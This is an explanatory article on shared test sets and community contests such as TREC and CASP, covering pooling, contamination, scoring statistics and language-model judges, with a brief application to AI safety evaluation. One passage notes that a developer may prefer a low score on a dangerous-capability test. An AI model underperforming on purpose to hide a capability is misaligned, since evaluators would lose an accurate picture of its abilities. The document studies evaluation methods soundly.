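# Shared test sets built and run through community contests, and their use in evaluating AI safety

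## What a shared test set is and how a contest builds one

A shared test set is a collection of questions, tasks or puzzles, with an agreed scoring method, that many research groups use to compare their systems. Sometimes one group builds the set once and publishes it. In other fields, a recurring public contest supplies new items, exposes faults in the old ones and sets a date for everyone to take the same test. Researchers in text retrieval, protein structure and software verification have long measured progress this way. Shared test sets are also useful in AI safety, because claims about what an AI system can do, or how well its protections hold, are hard to compare when each developer tests its own product on its own questions.

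A test set is made up of test items, each of which is a question, task or puzzle with a rule for scoring an answer. The ground truth is the answer or label that the scorer treats as correct, and it is usually but not always right. The held-out set consists of the items, or sometimes only their answers, that the organiser keeps from the people and systems under test. Custody means who holds that set, who may see it, and under what rules. The harness is the software that presents items to a system, sets its tools and limits, and records its answers. The harness can affect scores considerably, because a system with a calculator and an hour will often outscore the same system with neither.

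A contest has four roles. The organiser sets the rules and runs the contest, contributors supply test items, participants are the people or groups whose systems are tested, and assessors judge the entries or decide the correct answers. One person may hold several roles. In some contests the participants also write items, which adds expertise but creates a conflict of interest.

### One contest cycle

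In an invented example, a county archive wants software that can read the year of a baptism from a photograph of a parish register. As organiser, the archive asks local history societies for photographs and gets 520. Two specialists in old handwriting act as assessors. They read every photograph separately and agree on the year in 470. A third specialist settles 30 of the other 50, and the archive discards the remaining 20 because nobody can read them. Of the 500 items left, the archive publishes 100 with their answers for practice and keeps 400 secret as the held-out set.

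Six teams submit their programs and never see the 400 photographs. The harness cuts off the network, shows each program one photograph at a time, allows ten seconds for an answer, and records the four-digit year the program gives. A year that matches the ground truth exactly scores 1, and anything else scores 0.

Afterwards the archive shows each team the photographs its program got wrong, and one team disputes some of the answers. Until 1752 the English year began on 25 March, so a clerk who wrote "February 1702" meant the month that a modern calendar puts in 1703. The contest rules require the modern year. Both assessors had copied the clerk's year on nine items, so comparing their answers did not reveal the mistake. The archive corrects the nine answers, scores all the programs again, and announces that program A read 248 of the 400 correctly (62%) and program B 236 (59%). It then publishes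 the photographs with the corrected answers, retires them, and writes to the history societies for new ones. This full round of collecting items, testing entries, scoring, and releasing or retiring items is one contest cycle.

### The standard error of a score

Whether program A is really the better reader depends on how far luck in the choice of photographs could move the scores. If a system gets a share p of n items right, the standard error of its score is

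√( p(1 − p) / n ).

Each item is scored 1 or 0, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of scoring 1. Averaging n independent items divides that variance by n. A score of 60% on 100 items therefore has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 points. On 2,500 items it is about 1 point. Since roughly 95% of the chance variation falls within two standard errors, a score of 60% is compatible with a true ability of 50% to 70% on 100 items, and 58% to 62% on 2,500. Halving the error takes four times as many items, which is one reason test sets cost so much.

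Program A's score of 62% on 400 items has a standard error of 2.4 points. Because both programs read the same photographs, the fair way to compare them is to use only the items that one of them got right and the other got wrong. Suppose A alone was right on 40 items and B alone on 28. A then leads by 12 items, or 3 points, with a standard error of about 2.1 points. A lead of one and a half standard errors is weak evidence that A is better, so an archive that gave A the prize would be rewarding luck to a fair degree.

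The formula covers only the uncertainty that comes from which items happened to be chosen. It assumes the items are independent. If 40 of the photographs show one clerk's handwriting, a program that can read that clerk will get most of them right, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The formula also doesn't account for wrong answers in the ground truth, so printing standard errors beside the scores would not have reduced the damage from the archive's nine miscopied years.

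### From ALPAC to the common task method

Shared test sets are older than the contests. According to Soboroff's *Shared Data and Community Evaluations*, Cyril Cleverdon built what may have been the first test set for search in the 1960s, from 1,400 abstracts of aerospace articles and 200 queries. Over the next two decades, other organisations built their own sets, which stayed small, at 10,000 documents or fewer. Each set had its own bugs, partly because every group had to reinvent the method for building one.

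The push for regular tests came from disappointment with machine translation. In April 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences formed an Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. In *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee put government spending on machine translation and related subjects at about $20 million over ten years, and saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It printed machine translations of a Russian scientific text beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration, and the older sentences read better. The committee called such early results deceptively encouraging because the 1954 text had been simple or selected, which shows that a developer who chooses the test items can make a poor system look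 good. The committee also listed nine kinds of translation work that deserved support, and practical methods for evaluating translations came first.

Pierce was just as hard on speech recognition. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, quotes his verdict that such work "has been an experience, not an experiment", and his remarks that researchers won grants through glamour and deceit. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, attributes the funding winter that followed to these criticisms. Charles Wayne ended it in the mid-1980s by making evaluation the centre of a new programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Church thinks no other kind of programme could have been funded at the time, at least in America. DARPA has used such evaluations for most of its speech and language research since 1987, and an abstract from the 2011 meeting of the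 American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) describes them as originally an attempt to ensure against fraud.

Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, calls this approach the "common task method". After consulting the researchers, the organisers publish a detailed task definition and an evaluation plan. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that does not compete, writes the scoring software and also publishes it at the start. Participants receive data for training and practice tests. The organisers withhold the final test data for periodic public evaluations. When the results come out, participants must explain their methods to the sponsor and to one another.

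Both sceptics and researchers disliked the approach at first. Sceptics of Pierce's school said that one cannot turn water into gasoline, whatever one measures, and researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade. Liberman argues that it worked anyway, for three reasons. Funders could start a programme without fear of being fooled, and could continue it because they saw progress each year. Researchers had their own scoring software, so people who had objected to being tested twice a year began testing themselves every hour. And because everyone used the same data and the same measure, they could learn from each other's methods, which became so valuable that many groups joined without funding.

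It is harder to establish how much of the progress in speech and language technology came from the method itself. Liberman tells the story as an advocate, and there is no comparison case in which DARPA spent the same money without the tests. Computers also became much faster in those years. What people did at the time is perhaps better evidence. Groups that took part unpaid must have thought the contest was worth the effort. When officials from several agencies planned TIPSTER, a text-processing programme, in 1989, they envied DARPA's speech research and deliberately copied its method, according to one of them (Prange, in *Evaluation Driven Research*). They also concluded that the method's components did not guarantee success by themselves. A task had to be well beyond the state of the art, but not so far beyond it that nobody would try, and it had to allow more than one technical approach.

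### What a narrow measure leaves out

Choosing a measure is risky because contestants will work on whatever the organisers measure, whether or not it is the real problem. Prange illustrates this with the old story of a man who lost his watch across the street but searches for it under the lamp, where the light is better.

Karen Sparck Jones, a leading researcher in text retrieval at Cambridge, argued in *Automatic language and information processing* (2001) that this had already happened. She credited the contests with real gains, especially in speech recognition, where competition had refined a common technology and raised performance. But she objected that they tested a supposed core of each task and left out the person who would use the system. Suppose a reader wants documents on modern laser printing, and two relevant documents contain nearly the same useful passages. One system ranks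 the first document fifth and the second tenth, and another system reverses them. After ten documents the systems' formal scores are equal, but the reader's experience differs, and neither score reflects that the later document told the reader almost nothing new.

In speech recognition, the usual measure is word error rate, which counts the words a system inserts, drops or replaces when it transcribes speech. Many of these errors don't affect a search engine for recordings, because it normally ignores word order and small words such as "of". Beyond a certain quality, a better transcript may not make a better product, though engineers who work to lower the error rate assume it does.

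In information extraction, where a program fills in a form from a news story, even the ground truth can be in doubt. Sparck Jones imagines a report that nationalists kidnapped an ambassador and cited his country's delinquencies, and a form with a slot for the reason. The reason could be that he came from that country, that he formally represented it, or that he was conspicuous. The answer key must contain one answer, but nobody can justify the choice without knowing what the form is for.

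She wanted to keep common tests but bring in real users once the basic technology worked, and conceded that this would be difficult and expensive. The criticism is a limited problem for a contest meant to find the better of two algorithms, but a much more serious one when someone has to use the score to decide whether a system is safe to release. For example, a set of written questions on virology measures knowledge that could help a person make a weapon, but the danger depends on how much further that person gets with the system than without it.

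### Contamination, saturation and two kinds of safety test

Contamination is the exposure of a system to test items or answers before or during the test. The system's training data may include a published test set, or the system may look up the answers on the web during the test. A held-out set guards against this, but it becomes less reliable as participants test against it repeatedly. Saturation is the point at which the best systems score so high that a test no longer separates them. Errors in the ground truth can then decide which system ranks higher. If 2% of the answers are wrong, the difference between 97% and 98% may show only which system shares the assessors' mistakes.

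A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a protected network. The common task method relied on every participant wanting the highest possible score. In these evaluations, a developer may prefer a low score, and the test items may be unsafe to publish when the cycle ends.

A safeguard evaluation tests whether a system's protections against misuse hold under attack. Failures may be rare, and the formula for the standard error misleads when the measured failure rate is near 0% or 100%. If a safeguard stops all 100 attacks in a test, its measured failure rate and standard error are both zero. Yet a safeguard that fails 3% of the time would stop all 100 attacks in about one test out of twenty, if the attacks were independent. Real attackers also learn from each failed attempt, so their attempts are not independent.

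### Five questions to put to any contest

1. Where does the ground truth come from? It may come from a measurement of the physical world, a proof, an expert's judgement, or a program that checks whether an attack succeeded. In text retrieval the assessors judge mainly what the participants' systems found.

2. Who checks it? The archive's assessors checked each other and missed nine errors that a participant caught. Participants have every reason to look for mistakes that cost them points and rather less reason to report the ones that helped.

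3. Who has custody of the held-out set? A neutral body, a company that also enters the contest and a sponsor with a stake in the result invite different degrees of trust. The rules on who may see the items matter as much as who holds them.

4. How does the organiser renew the items? Some fields get fresh material every year from work that people would do anyway. Others must commission every item, and will be tempted to reuse old ones.

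5. Who pays? Prange's list of what a sponsor must budget for over several years covers preparing the data, funding a core group of research teams, giving some help to others, and running the evaluations and workshops. He warns that there are no short cuts in the data work, dull as it looks. When DARPA wanted a test collection of about a million documents in 1991, it turned to NIST, which, as Soboroff points out, could absorb a cost beyond the means of any single research team.

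## The Text REtrieval Conference: judging what the participants found

NIST offered DARPA a workshop as well as a collection. The workshop became the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which first met in 1992 and has run every year since. Participants bring search systems. Each system receives a large set of documents and a description of what somebody wants to know, called a topic, and has to return a list with the relevant documents at the top. The topics are the test items, and a run is one system's lists for all of them. The ground truth is a set of relevance judgments, which are an assessor's decisions about which documents are relevant to each topic.

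Most of the assessors are retired intelligence analysts, according to *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026). The assessor who wrote a topic usually also judges which documents are relevant to it.

### Judging a pool

Judging every document for every topic would take too long. The collection from TREC's eighth meeting, in 1999, had about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, which would mean about 26 million decisions. At half a minute each, one person would need more than a hundred working years. The article *TREC* in *Communications of the ACM* points out that a random sample doesn't help, because relevant documents are too rare. If a topic has 100 relevant documents in that collection, a random sample of 1,700 documents will contain about 0.3 of them on average.

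NIST adopted pooling, which Sparck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen had proposed in 1975. Pooling merges the top documents from many runs, usually 100 per topic from each, and removes the duplicates. The assessors judge only the documents in the pool, and every document outside it counts as irrelevant. In *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, a lecture on her career in evaluation, Ellen Voorhees reports that NIST pooled 71 runs for the 1999 collection, which left 86,830 judgments to make.

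Suppose three systems, A, B and C, search for documents on lead in drinking water, and NIST pools the top three documents from each. The pool holds only six, because some appear on more than one list. A system's score is the share of its top three that the assessor judged relevant. A year later, somebody tests a new system, D, on the same collection.

| Rank | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
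| 1 | doc 1, relevant | doc 2, relevant | doc 5, relevant | doc 7, never judged |
| 2 | doc 2, relevant | doc 4, relevant | doc 2, relevant | doc 8, never judged |
| 3 | doc 3, irrelevant | doc 1, relevant | doc 6, irrelevant | doc 2, relevant |
| Score | 2/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Documents 7 and 8 are medical articles about "plumbism", an old name for lead poisoning, and both are relevant. Systems A, B and C searched for the word "lead" and missed them. System D should get the same score as B, but it comes last.

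In 1998, Justin Zobel devised a test for this unfairness, known as leave-out-uniques. For each participant, the tester deletes from the ground truth the relevant documents that only that participant's run found, then scores the run again as if it had not contributed. C loses document 5 and its score drops from 2/3 to 1/3, while B loses document 4 and drops from 3/3 to 2/3. Three entries are therefore too few to make a collection that is fair to outsiders.

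The real collections did much better. Soboroff and Awad report that a run's unique documents raised its score by 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most on the 1996 collection, and by 2.2% on average on the 1994 collection. Zobel and Donna Harman separately confirmed that the pools had missed relevant documents. But most of the missed documents belonged to topics that already had many relevant ones, and they affected all runs about equally, so comparisons between systems stayed fair.

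A weakness of leave-out-uniques is that the absent system still comes from the same generation as the others. Voorhees, Soboroff and Jimmy Lin therefore ran five systems from 2021 on the 1999 collection. Three of them were built on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The researchers pooled these runs with old ones that NIST had never pooled, and obtained 3,842 new judgments. Only 158 of the newly judged documents were relevant, and no single run had found more than 23 of them.

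They used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings before and after. Tau is the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.993, so about one pair in 300 changed order. Voorhees grants that this can't prove the collection fair to every future system. But a system's score would be badly wrong only if the system found many new relevant documents and ranked them above the known ones.

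### When the collection outgrows the pool

This good record depended on deep pools and fairly small collections. Pools can't grow in proportion to the collection, because assessors have limited time. In a large collection, so many documents repeat the topic's own words that they fill the pool, and a system that finds relevant documents without those words is then in the same position as system D. NIST encountered this problem in 2005.

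TREC has tried to choose more cleverly which documents to judge. In 2017 it borrowed a method from the mathematics of slot machines. The assessor keeps reading from whichever run has been yielding relevant documents. This can be unfair when judgments are scarce. Voorhees describes a simulation in which one topic had 324 relevant documents and a single run had 98 of them in its top 100. That run supplied a third of the relevant documents the method collected, to the exclusion of others.

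A different method combined shallow pools with a program that learns from the judgments so far and suggests which documents to read next. It produced acceptable collections in 2019 and 2020 but failed in 2021, when the corpus was 3.7 times as large. For 40 of the 57 topics, more than half of what the assessors read was relevant, so they were far from finding all the relevant documents. Nobody could fairly score a later system on that collection. Even the participants' own runs were hard to compare, because nearly all of them filled their top ranks with relevant documents. Anyone who compiles a list of software flaws or successful attacks from what today's systems have found will have the same problem scoring later systems.

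### A year at TREC

TREC divides its work into tracks, each built around one kind of search. Volunteers propose a track in at most four pages, which must cover the task, the documents, the source of the judgments and the people likely to take part. A programme committee chooses among the proposals. Existing tracks must reapply every year, and the committee generally has to close one to make room for a new one. NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) sets a deadline of 27 September 2026 for proposals and 16 October for decisions.

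Participants get documents and practice topics in the spring. The organisers release the test topics two or three weeks before runs are due, according to NIST's *TREC Lingo*. Most 2026 deadlines fall between June and August. Assessors then judge what the participants found, and participants receive the judgments and their scores around the end of September. They discuss the results in November and publish in February. After an embargo that gives participants time to write up their work, NIST makes the data available to other researchers.

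The answers cannot leak before participants submit their runs, because nobody has made the judgments yet. Once released, the judgments carry the usual risk of contamination.

New topics every year also make it impossible to measure progress by comparing annual scores. A group at Cornell University solved this by keeping the version of its search system, SMART, from each of the first eight TRECs and running every version on every collection. *TREC* reports that the latest versions scored about twice as high as the earliest. Because SMART's results had tracked those of the other participants, the field probably improved by a similar amount.

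NIST publishes a ranking but declares no winner, and it forbids participants to advertise their results. The ban presumably makes it easier for companies to enter an experiment that might go badly. Taxpayers bear much of the cost. In a 2010 assessment quoted by Voorhees, the research institute RTI International estimated that each dollar invested in TREC brought researchers at least $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits.

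### Does it matter who judges?

Two people who read the same document often disagree about whether it is relevant. In a study published in 2000, Voorhees tested how this disagreement affects the evaluation of systems. She obtained three independent sets of judgments for each of 48 topics from 1995, then scored the same runs with different combinations of them. One version counted a document as relevant if any assessor had accepted it, and another only if all of them had. The scores changed with the judgments, but the systems stayed in much the same order, probably because an assessor's strictness affects every system and individual quirks partly cancel out over 48 topics.

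Changing the assessor affects rankings more when the task is less clear-cut. When TREC asked systems to define terms such as "golden parachute", rankings from different assessors had a tau of 0.85, compared with more than 0.9 for short factual answers. In every case the order of the systems is stable, but their scores may not be, so a regulator who wanted to know whether a system had passed a fixed mark could get a different answer from a different assessor.

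### Language models as assessors

If one assessor can substitute for another, perhaps a language model can too. The idea is tempting because judging a typical track takes six contractors two to four weeks, according to *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024). TREC's most popular track in 2025 was retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Its assessors covered 22 of the 105 topics.

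Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tested replacing human assessors with a language model on the previous year's RAG track, using 77 runs from 19 teams. For 27 topics, NIST's assessors judged the pools in the usual way, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the same passages from 0 to 3. On a measure of the top 20 results, the two rankings of the runs had a tau of 0.89, meaning they disagreed on the order of about one pair of runs in 18. Within single topics, the average tau was only 0.55.

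For another 59 topics, the assessors saw only the passages that the model hadn't rejected, and for about half of these topics they also saw its grades. Upadhyay and colleagues found that this mixed approach didn't clearly improve the rankings, and concluded that the model alone could replace the assessors for comparing runs.

GPT-4o graded more generously than the human assessors, who agreed with 263 of its top grades and lowered 384 by one step. One query asked what Marius changed in the Roman empire, and a passage of quiz clues described him without naming him. GPT-4o identified him and gave the passage full marks, but the assessor gave it none. The study had no second human assessor for the same topics, so it can't show whether GPT-4o disagrees with an assessor more than another person would.

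Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, again found close agreement between models and assessors on the ranking of runs, this time using a panel of models. Both rankings put the same two runs first and second out of 46 search runs. The panel ranked the assessors' fourth run eighth and their ninth run fifth, but the assessors' scores for those two runs were only 0.013 apart, and 22 topics are probably too few to separate them.

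The scores themselves differed much more between the assessors and GPT-4.1. The assessors found that the best system's written answers covered 39% of the essential facts listed for each topic. GPT-4.1 gave the same system 48% using the same list, and it gave the weakest system 12%, double the assessors' 6%. Participants could also submit their own relevance labels, but even the best entries had an agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the assessors. Poor labels can still produce a good ranking, and *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) found the same on two other TREC collections.

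A high tau may also be less impressive than it looks. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that tau rises when the systems being compared include both very good and very bad ones, even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. Voorhees had a model judge about 80,000 documents from the 1999 collection and got a tau of 0.88, almost the same as in the 2024 study. Yet one of the 129 runs fell 74 places. The large changes in rank were among the manual runs, where people had helped to write the queries.

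Soboroff makes the more general objection that deciding whether a document is relevant is the same task as retrieving it, so an evaluation with a model as judge measures how closely a system resembles that model. If a better system finds a relevant document that the judge wrongly rejected, the find is scored as an error. No system can score higher than the judge model itself would, and a better model released later will look worse than its predecessor. In a 2001 experiment, Soboroff had labelled documents from the pool as relevant at random, and the best systems looked like the worst, because they had succeeded by finding documents that the others missed.

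Soboroff admits that a human answer key also sets a ceiling, but he accepts it because search systems are meant to match human understanding. He also allows exceptions, such as a model trained on assessors' judgments for the topics in the test, since it has information that the participants' systems don't. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), which Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz, two other researchers in text retrieval, had helped to write, discusses why anyone with a good enough model judge wouldn't use it as the search engine. One practical reason it gives is that the judge can be larger and slower. By 2024 Clarke and Dietz had published a paper, cited in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025), whose title says that model-based assessment "still can't replace human relevance assessment".

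The reliability of a model's judgments therefore depends heavily on whether it is more capable than the systems it judges. On the 2025 RAG track, it often wasn't. GPT-4.1 helped to judge the answers and, going by the run names, also wrote several of them. The evidence supports using models to rank a wide range of systems cheaply, but not to pick the best one or set a pass mark. The same caution applies to automatic evaluators of harmful responses.

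Soboroff, who also co-authored the 2024 study, chairs the committee that chooses the tracks. In its call for 2027, the committee describes automatic assessment as "research topics rather than accepted practice", and says correlation with past TREC rankings is not enough to validate a new method. It also tells proposers not to count on NIST's assessors, because NIST can't predict its resources that far ahead. Organisers who can't find human judges elsewhere will struggle to meet both conditions.

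TREC is smaller in 2026. The 2025 round had ten tracks and 73 groups from 23 countries. NIST's *Call for Participation* lists seven tracks for 2026, and six of the 2025 tracks are missing. The RAG track continued, and *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) describes one team's entry. A new track, AutoJudge, turns the dispute into a contest. Participants submit model judges, which label runs from other tracks before the official judgments exist, and the organisers then rank the judges by how well they match the assessors. Dietz and Clarke are among the coordinators. *Judging the Judges* (2025) describes an earlier contest, which collected 42 sets of model-made labels for a 2023 TREC collection that already had official judgments.

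Inexpensive judges matter more now than when systems returned lists of documents. Once an assessor has judged a document, the judgment can be reused for every later system that retrieves that document. But a language model writes a new answer each time, and nobody has a reliable way to match it against the answers already judged. Soboroff and Awad acknowledge that current methods for these tasks take a lot of labour and don't produce reusable collections.

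## CASP: testing predictions against structures not yet published

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) tests methods that compute a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids, or residues. A protein is a chain of residues that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the residues from a gene quickly and cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment may take months or years. Participants can't look up the answers in either CASP or TREC, but CASP's answers come from laboratory measurements, while TREC's are opinions that assessors form after the systems have run. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP, which has run every two years since 1994.

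The contest uses the delay between solving a structure and publishing it. A laboratory that has a new structure, or expects one soon, gives the organisers the sequence and keeps the structure secret. The organisers publish the sequence as a test item, called a target. Participants submit their predicted structures, called models. Assessors compare the models with the laboratory's result only after the deadline.

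### How a laboratory offers a target

For the 2026 round, CASP17, a laboratory could offer a structure as a target by filling in a form, sending an email, or ticking a box when it deposited the structure in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimental structures. The PDB withholds structures offered through the tick box for eight weeks. According to CASP's *Target Submission Instructions*, other donors must wait at least a month between offering a target and releasing its structure. Until prediction closes, they may not make anything about the structure public, including preprints, abstracts and pictures on a web page.

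Donors had until 10 July to suggest targets and until 1 September to submit the atomic coordinates, which can stay confidential even after the assessment. In return, CASP invites them to co-author papers in a special journal issue. The reward is modest, but donors would have done the experiments anyway. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that 56 groups from 15 countries supplied 101 targets for CASP16, the 2024 round. Few organisers could afford to commission that many experiments, and a similar body for biology tests might not find such willing donors.

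Dozens of laboratories therefore hold the answers. The organisers have few answers to protect while predictions are being accepted, but they rely on every contributing laboratory to keep its structures confidential.

### Deadlines, five models and independent assessors

CASP17 released its targets between 27 April and 31 July. Some participants enter servers, programs that answer without human help. Others are expert groups, whose members can study and adjust the output. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, servers usually get 72 hours for targets reserved for them, and expert groups get two weeks.

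The windows were often shorter for RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that folds as proteins do, because laboratories can solve some RNA structures quickly. CASP's *Target List* (2026) shows the first RNA target opening on 27 April and closing on 29 April. A short window leaves less time for a structure to leak, but it also excludes slow methods.

A team can normally submit up to five models per target. If each model has an independent 20% chance of getting a hard target right, the chance that at least one of five is right is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With fifty models, at least one would almost certainly be right, so a contest without a limit would reward teams for submitting more guesses. Participants also mark one model as their first choice. In the 2024 round, CASP (2024) counted 29,987 first choices among 128,161 submissions.

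The organisers appoint independent assessors for each category and publish their names. For CASP17, a researcher at the University of Basel judged small molecules bound to proteins, and a team from Poznan and Strasbourg judged RNA. Under the rules of CASP (2026), assessors can't compete in the parts of the contest they assess, and participants may not contact them directly. Assessors may add new measures, which could let them favour a method if they chose the measure after seeing the models. Where possible, CASP also applies the previous round's criteria, so readers can see what difference the new ones make. Participants who don't publish an abstract of their method won't be recognised by the assessors or invited to give a talk at the conference.

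### Scoring a model with GDT_TS

The main accuracy score for single proteins is GDT_TS, which stands for global distance test, total score. Software lays the model over the experimental structure and measures how far each residue is from its measured position, using one carbon atom per residue. The score is

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom.

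Take a fragment of ten residues with errors of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.5, 1.8, 3.2, 6 and 12 ångströms. Five residues are within 1 ångström, seven within 2, eight within 4 and nine within 8. The score is (50 + 70 + 80 + 90) / 4, or 72.5 out of 100. (The real software looks for the best overlay separately at each threshold, but the example keeps one overlay throughout.)

Another common measure, root mean square deviation (RMSD), is the square root of the average squared error. Here it is 4.4 ångströms, mostly because of the last residue. If that residue were 30 ångströms out instead of 12, the RMSD would rise to 9.8, but GDT_TS would stay at 72.5. GDT_TS is therefore the fairer measure for a good model with one badly placed end. But it doesn't improve when an error already below 1 ångström shrinks further, and it leaves out most of the atoms, including many that matter in designing a drug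 to fit the protein.

### From AlphaFold2 to a plateau

At CASP14 in 2020, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4 and an average error of about 1.6 ångströms, SciTechDaily reported. Moult said that a score of around 90 is informally considered competitive with experimental results. He told Fortune (2020) that AlphaFold2 was accurate to within about an atom's width for two-thirds of the more than 100 proteins, and it was far ahead of every other method.

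The best scores for single proteins rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, although DeepMind had released AlphaFold3 by then. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that most models are now as close to the measured structure as measurement uncertainty allows. In 2024 an assessor used the models to suggest possible improvements to three of the experimental structures. Measurement uncertainty explains the slow progress better for the high scores than for the low ones. The assessors divided some proteins into parts and scored 54 units in all. The best model scored below 90 on 21 of them, 18 of which came from proteins of at least 500 residues.

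The next large advance was in predicting complexes, where two or more chains bind together. Assessors use a contact score that combines the share of predicted contacts between chains that are real with the share of real contacts that the model predicted. If a model predicts 40 contacts, 30 of them real, and the experiment found 50, the shares are 0.75 and 0.60. The score is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67. Scores rose greatly in 2022, at CASP15, when participants applied AlphaFold's methods to complexes. They rose a little more in 2024, to about 0.8, but the assessor suspected that the new targets were slightly easier.

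As at TREC, running older programs on the new items gives a fairer comparison. In CASP16, other researchers ran AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 on the same targets as the new entries. AlphaFold3 was modestly better than AlphaFold2, and the best participants were usually slightly better than AlphaFold3.

Results in the other categories were much weaker.

| Category in CASP16 | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
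| Single proteins | 54 scored units | Median of the best scores above 90, almost unchanged since 2022 |
| Protein complexes | 40 targets | Contact score about 0.8 |
| Antibodies and nanobodies bound to their targets | 8 targets | Leading group still did poorly on 3 |
| RNA | 42 targets | Deep learning no better than older methods |
| Drug-like molecules bound to proteins | 4 sets from two drug companies | AlphaFold3's median error just over 1 ångström |
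| Molecules with several distinct shapes | 10 targets | 5 partial successes, 1 with high accuracy for a new shape |

The success rate for drug molecules also depends heavily on the error threshold. Researchers usually count an error below 2.5 ångströms as a success. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that a chemist choosing the next compound to make would accept that, and consider 1 ångström more realistic. About half of AlphaFold3's predictions met that stricter threshold. Participants also had to rank the molecules by how strongly they bind. These rankings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.42 with the measurements, which means about 29% of pairs were in the wrong order. The rankings didn't improve when participants were given the experimental structures.

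An unpublished target can still be easy if the public archive contains something similar. The archive already held fragments of many of these drug-like molecules, and a separate study cited by Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that accuracy falls dramatically on novel complexes. Both old and new methods did very badly on RNA when no related structure was available. Secrecy keeps programs from looking up the answer, but assessors still need to check how much a program could have copied from related structures.

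### Moving the contest toward what still fails

For CASP17 the organisers chose categories where deep learning had fallen short: immune complexes, RNA and DNA, drug-like molecules, and molecules with several shapes. They kept proteins but asked for difficult ones, such as very large or viral proteins. They told donors that a target AlphaFold3 can model well is probably too easy, and asked for targets it models poorly.

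They also narrowed the accuracy-estimation category, which had largely served its purpose. In 2024, one group supplied about 8,040 models per target, and participants had to pick the most accurate. For single proteins, the best outside methods typically picked a model about 0.05 worse than the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models chosen using AlphaFold2's own confidence estimates were only about 0.02 worse. CASP17 therefore stopped testing outside estimates for single proteins but kept the test for complexes.

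For complexes, the organisers used to tell participants how many copies of each chain the complex contained, which a working biologist may not know. To make the task more realistic, CASP17 released each target without that number, collected predicted structures, and then released the target again with the number. Comparing the two stages shows how much of the error comes from getting the number wrong.

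Choosing hard targets keeps the contest useful to researchers but makes its average scores harder to interpret. A low average in 2026 could reflect harder targets rather than worse programs. If donors followed the advice closely, AlphaFold3 would also be at a disadvantage, because the targets would be chosen for its failures and a program with different weaknesses would look better on them. TREC's pools have the opposite bias, in favour of systems like the ones that built them.

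CASP17 attracted 269 registered groups, according to CASP (2026), compared with 209 in 2024. The organisers scheduled the conference in Rome for 30 November 2026. That day, Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had ranked first for single proteins, immune complexes, complexes overall and predicting the number of copies of each chain.

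Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and selects among their answers. The approach is plausible, because in 2024 the best model for a target often came from a group other than the overall leader. But the report's information came from the supercomputer centre, which was part of the winning team, and the report gives rankings without scores, so we can't tell from it whether the plateau of 2024 has ended or how much predictions of immune complexes have improved.

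### Cancelled targets and small samples

CASP's procedure can't stop a rival laboratory from publishing. On 4 June 2026 the organisers released a target that combined a piece of viral RNA with a protein, then cancelled it the next day because another group had released a structure. The donor had broken no rule, and a longer embargo wouldn't have helped.

Donors also make mistakes and miss deadlines. CASP released a short RNA target on 31 July and cancelled it because the sequence was wrong, but only on 30 August, two weeks after the final deadline. In 2022 the organisers cancelled five of 98 targets because no structure was available when the assessment began.

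Some categories have too few targets for firm conclusions. In 2024, the leading group on immune complexes avoided a poor result on five of eight targets, or 62.5%. The standard error on that share is 17 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a true rate from about 30% to well over 90%. CASP17 aimed for a larger and more varied set, but looking for difficult targets leaves fewer to choose from. Over sixteen rounds, donors had provided about 1,300 targets, or roughly 80 per round across all categories.

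A list can also provide fewer independent tests than it has entries. The nucleic-acid list for 2026 has 66 entries, including four mutants of the same RNA enzyme. A program that can model one mutant will probably do well on the other three. Some entries also repeat a molecule in a different state or with a different partner.

### The lapsed grant and DeepMind's gift

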